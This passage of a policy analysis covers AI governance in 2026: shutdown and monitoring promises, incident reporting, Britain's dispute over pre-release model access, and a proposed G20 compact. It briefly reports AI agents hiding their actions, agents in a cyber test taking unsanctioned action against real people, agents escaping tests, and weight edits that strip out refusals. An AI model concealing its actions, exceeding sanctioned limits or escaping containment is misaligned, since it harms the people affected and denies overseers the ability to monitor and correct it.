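The promise to build shutdown mechanisms goes further than some existing law in that it covers training and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in began at these stages, and the EU's AI Act may not apply to them. The promise is limited to operations within a developer's control, which is unavoidable because nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public. The developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", altering a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but promised no particular action against it.

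A company can use a shutdown switch only if it knows something is wrong, and OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Monitoring is therefore at least as important as the switch, but the developers only recognised its importance. To check the shutdown promise, an evaluator would need to measure how long the company takes to notice a runaway agent as well as how long it takes to stop one.

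Governments would also not have learned about the break-in any sooner under the declaration. The signatories see value in sharing timely information and agreeing on how to classify incidents, but the declaration sets no deadline, unlike the EU's Code and the Illinois law. A common classification would still be useful, because two countries cannot exchange warnings reliably if one counts only incidents that cause injury.

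### Pressure or substitute

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the declaration, but that voluntary promises have failed before and this one has no regulators to follow it up. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, likewise said that the text lacks enforcement power.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticises the Call for Control more broadly. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians have lost control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or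 fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

Governments can pursue both enforcement and a treaty, though Spielkamp is right that enforcement could begin sooner. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the Call in September, and in October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The worry that declarations will replace enforcement is more convincing in Canada, which has signed both. Global News reports that the Canadian government also chose a voluntary agreement with AI companies on the effects of data centres, and that it is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, a signatory of the Paris text. A government with a large stake in a developer has a financial reason to prefer promises to strict rules.

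The opposing view is that a public promise gives other people something to enforce. Wong makes a version of this argument for his pilot, which he hopes will build confidence before countries attempt a wider framework. The Seoul commitments partly support this view. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois has since passed a law under which auditors will check whether developers follow theirs. Lawmakers might have demanded such frameworks anyway, but requiring an audit was easier once the frameworks existed.

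Governments, by contrast, have not produced the shared risk thresholds they planned in Seoul. Given that record, the Paris signatories are more likely to agree on a reporting format than on a common limit on risk. The nine companies could publish their next test results in a shared format without waiting for any government.

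## Britain's access dispute and G20 proposal

A shared reporting format lets governments read the results of tests that others have run. To run its own tests before a model's release, a government needs access to the model, which Britain has to request from foreign-owned companies. AISI, which coordinates the Network, is one of the best-funded public testers in the world, but it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

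### What developers give AISI

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release, according to a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI. Developers take part voluntarily. The technology ministry described the memorandum that the government signed with Google DeepMind that December as "voluntary, not legally binding" (DSIT, 2025). In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards (AI Security Institute, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

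The access can go well beyond what a customer gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes opening its systems to AISI at various stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse for testing, along with its internal misuse policy and versions of its models without some guardrails.

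If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make anthrax, a customer cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or its guardrails are blocking it. AISI can test a version without guardrails to see what information the model can provide, then try to bypass the guardrails on the normal version to see how hard that information is to get.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff of about 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. They report their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. Developers do not tell AISI how they train their models, and AISI cannot stop a release. In January, an MP asked what the government could do if AISI found that a model might help someone build a chemical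 or nuclear weapon. In his written reply, Narayan mentioned procurement rules and laws for particular sectors, but no power to delay or ban the model.

### What happened in September and October

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners that did not include AISI. In April, AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to receive an earlier Mythos model for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, according to Enikos'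 *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

The public record is firm up to this point, but less so on a broader request that Politico reported on 24 September. Citing a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, both anonymous, Politico said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both companies declined to comment, and British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

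The American official called the request US policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". If so, presumably either American testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it or the policy was newer than the official implied. It is also unclear whether AISI had early access to the models that the two companies released on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

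On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this as the end of an American block. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to "retain access", which suggests that AISI had never entirely lost it. The only model he named is Google's, while Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

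### The American case for going first

The Trump administration's stated reason is security. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so a government might reasonably want to fix its own systems before even an ally has the model. Each extra organisation with access to a version without guardrails also gives spies another target.

The record of the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this argument some support. AISI disclosed that during a cybersecurity test in July, agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It has since made its testing environment more secure and acknowledges that work remains. But agents have also escaped from tests at American companies, so the incident is a reason for better containment everywhere and does not show that British testers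 are unusually careless.

The longer an American review takes, the less time AISI has to test a model before its release. If a developer finishes a model four weeks before release, a one-week American review leaves AISI three weeks for its own tests. If the review takes four weeks, AISI gets the model on the same day as customers, too late to persuade the developer to fix a flaw before release. The American testing centre was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star, while the British government has backed AISI with £360 million. The figures may cover different periods, but a centre with so little money could easily become a bottleneck.

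The two institutes could save time by testing a model together, as they did in July with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each institute could also check the other's work, though Washington would not be able to repair its systems before Britain saw the model.

### A method without a model

Britain led the drafting of the Network's testing guidance, but the guidance is of little use to an institute without access to the model. The British government's latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but this does not solve the access problem.

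An institute without early access can test a model after release, but usually with the safeguards on and when people may already be misusing it. It can rely on American results, but cannot repeat the tests behind them. It can also test models whose weights anyone can download, but if it tested only these, it would be months behind the frontier. In July, AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

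The same gap gives early access much of its value. When AISI tests a new closed model, it learns roughly what criminals may be able to download four to seven months after its release. Hospitals and banks can use that time to prepare. If an American review delayed AISI's access until two months after release, hospitals and banks would lose between 29% and 50% of their preparation time.

Narayan seems aware of how weak Britain's position is. He told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering new laws (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

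The EU already has such a law, which lets the Commission demand access to models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Developers that refused would risk losing access to what The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* ranks as the world's third-largest AI market. But a condition on sales in Britain would not obviously cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, or a model that a developer kept for its own staff.

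### AISI's best practice and its November warning

On the day of Narayan's speech, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper gives AISI's view of the challenges developers face and the technical practices they most urgently need, and explains how AISI will work with industry and others to develop those practices. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot make developers adopt them.

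Turning AISI's practices into a formal standard through SC 42 could take years and would give China a vote. In October, Britain also agreed with Canada to develop compatible AI security standards, look for areas where common international standards are most needed, and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Two allies can agree on a text faster than 35 countries can, but they would still need American companies to follow it.

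On 30 November, AISI published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, explaining why it thinks the work is urgent. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next. Inc. Russia reports some of its figures. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day. The companies supplied much of this data. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed entirely without people.

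AISI concluded that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI said it was highly uncertain and acknowledged that shortages of computing power and training data might slow progress.

The letter also shows that access just before release may be too late. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, and may never sell some. Such a model might already have written much of its successor's code by the time AISI received it.

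AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. The government promised details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but AISI had not published any drafts by early December. It is too soon to know whether the standards will set limits on risk or, like the Network's guidance, only describe methods.

### The Manchester Compact

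Burnham discussed the letter with a parliamentary committee on the day AISI published it and called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree on the Compact at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes four guardrails for the Compact. The table pairs each with existing rules or promises that negotiators could build on.

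| Guardrail | Existing rules or promises | What negotiators would have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The Paris Declaration's promise of ways to shut models down | How quickly a developer must notice and stop a runaway agent |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code and in Illinois law | Which incidents count and which governments hear about them |
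| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | The White House pledge on outside evaluators; Illinois's annual audit | Who chooses the experts and what they can see |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | The Paris Declaration's planned framework for testing cyber and weapons risks | How anyone would measure whether AI is a "force for good" |

At the United Nations in September, Burnham had called for global standards to ensure "the transparency and access we need", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. The November guardrails do not mention governments' access to models or specify whose experts should check the developers, so an American company could satisfy the Compact by hiring an American auditor, without showing AISI the model.

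Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the 2027 summit. According to ITPro, AISI found that by February the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling in less than five months. At that pace, the length would grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3).

### Can the G20 agree?

The G20 includes eight of the Network's ten members (all except Kenya and Singapore) as well as China and India. A Compact would therefore cover the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, neither of which signed the declarations in New York or Paris. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block it. In September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan points to the rivalry between the United States and China as a particular difficulty, and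 notes that the Compact is still only a British proposal.

Both countries could probably accept a sentence about human control, which Xi has already endorsed. The White House pledge supports outside evaluation, so Trump might accept it in principle if American companies could choose the evaluators. A right for foreign governments to test American models before release seems much less likely, especially if Politico's report is accurate.

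Britain may have a better chance of getting such access in direct talks with Washington. American companies benefit when AISI finds flaws in their models, and the two governments announced a partnership on military AI in the same week as Politico's report. The governments could agree, for example, to give AISI 20 working days with each model between the American review and the model's release.

That would help other countries only if AISI could share what it learned. Burnham has offered them AISI's expertise, but The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The government usually will not reveal which models AISI has received, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" in another written answer. An official in Kenya might therefore learn that AISI was worried about a new model, but not which tests caused the concern.
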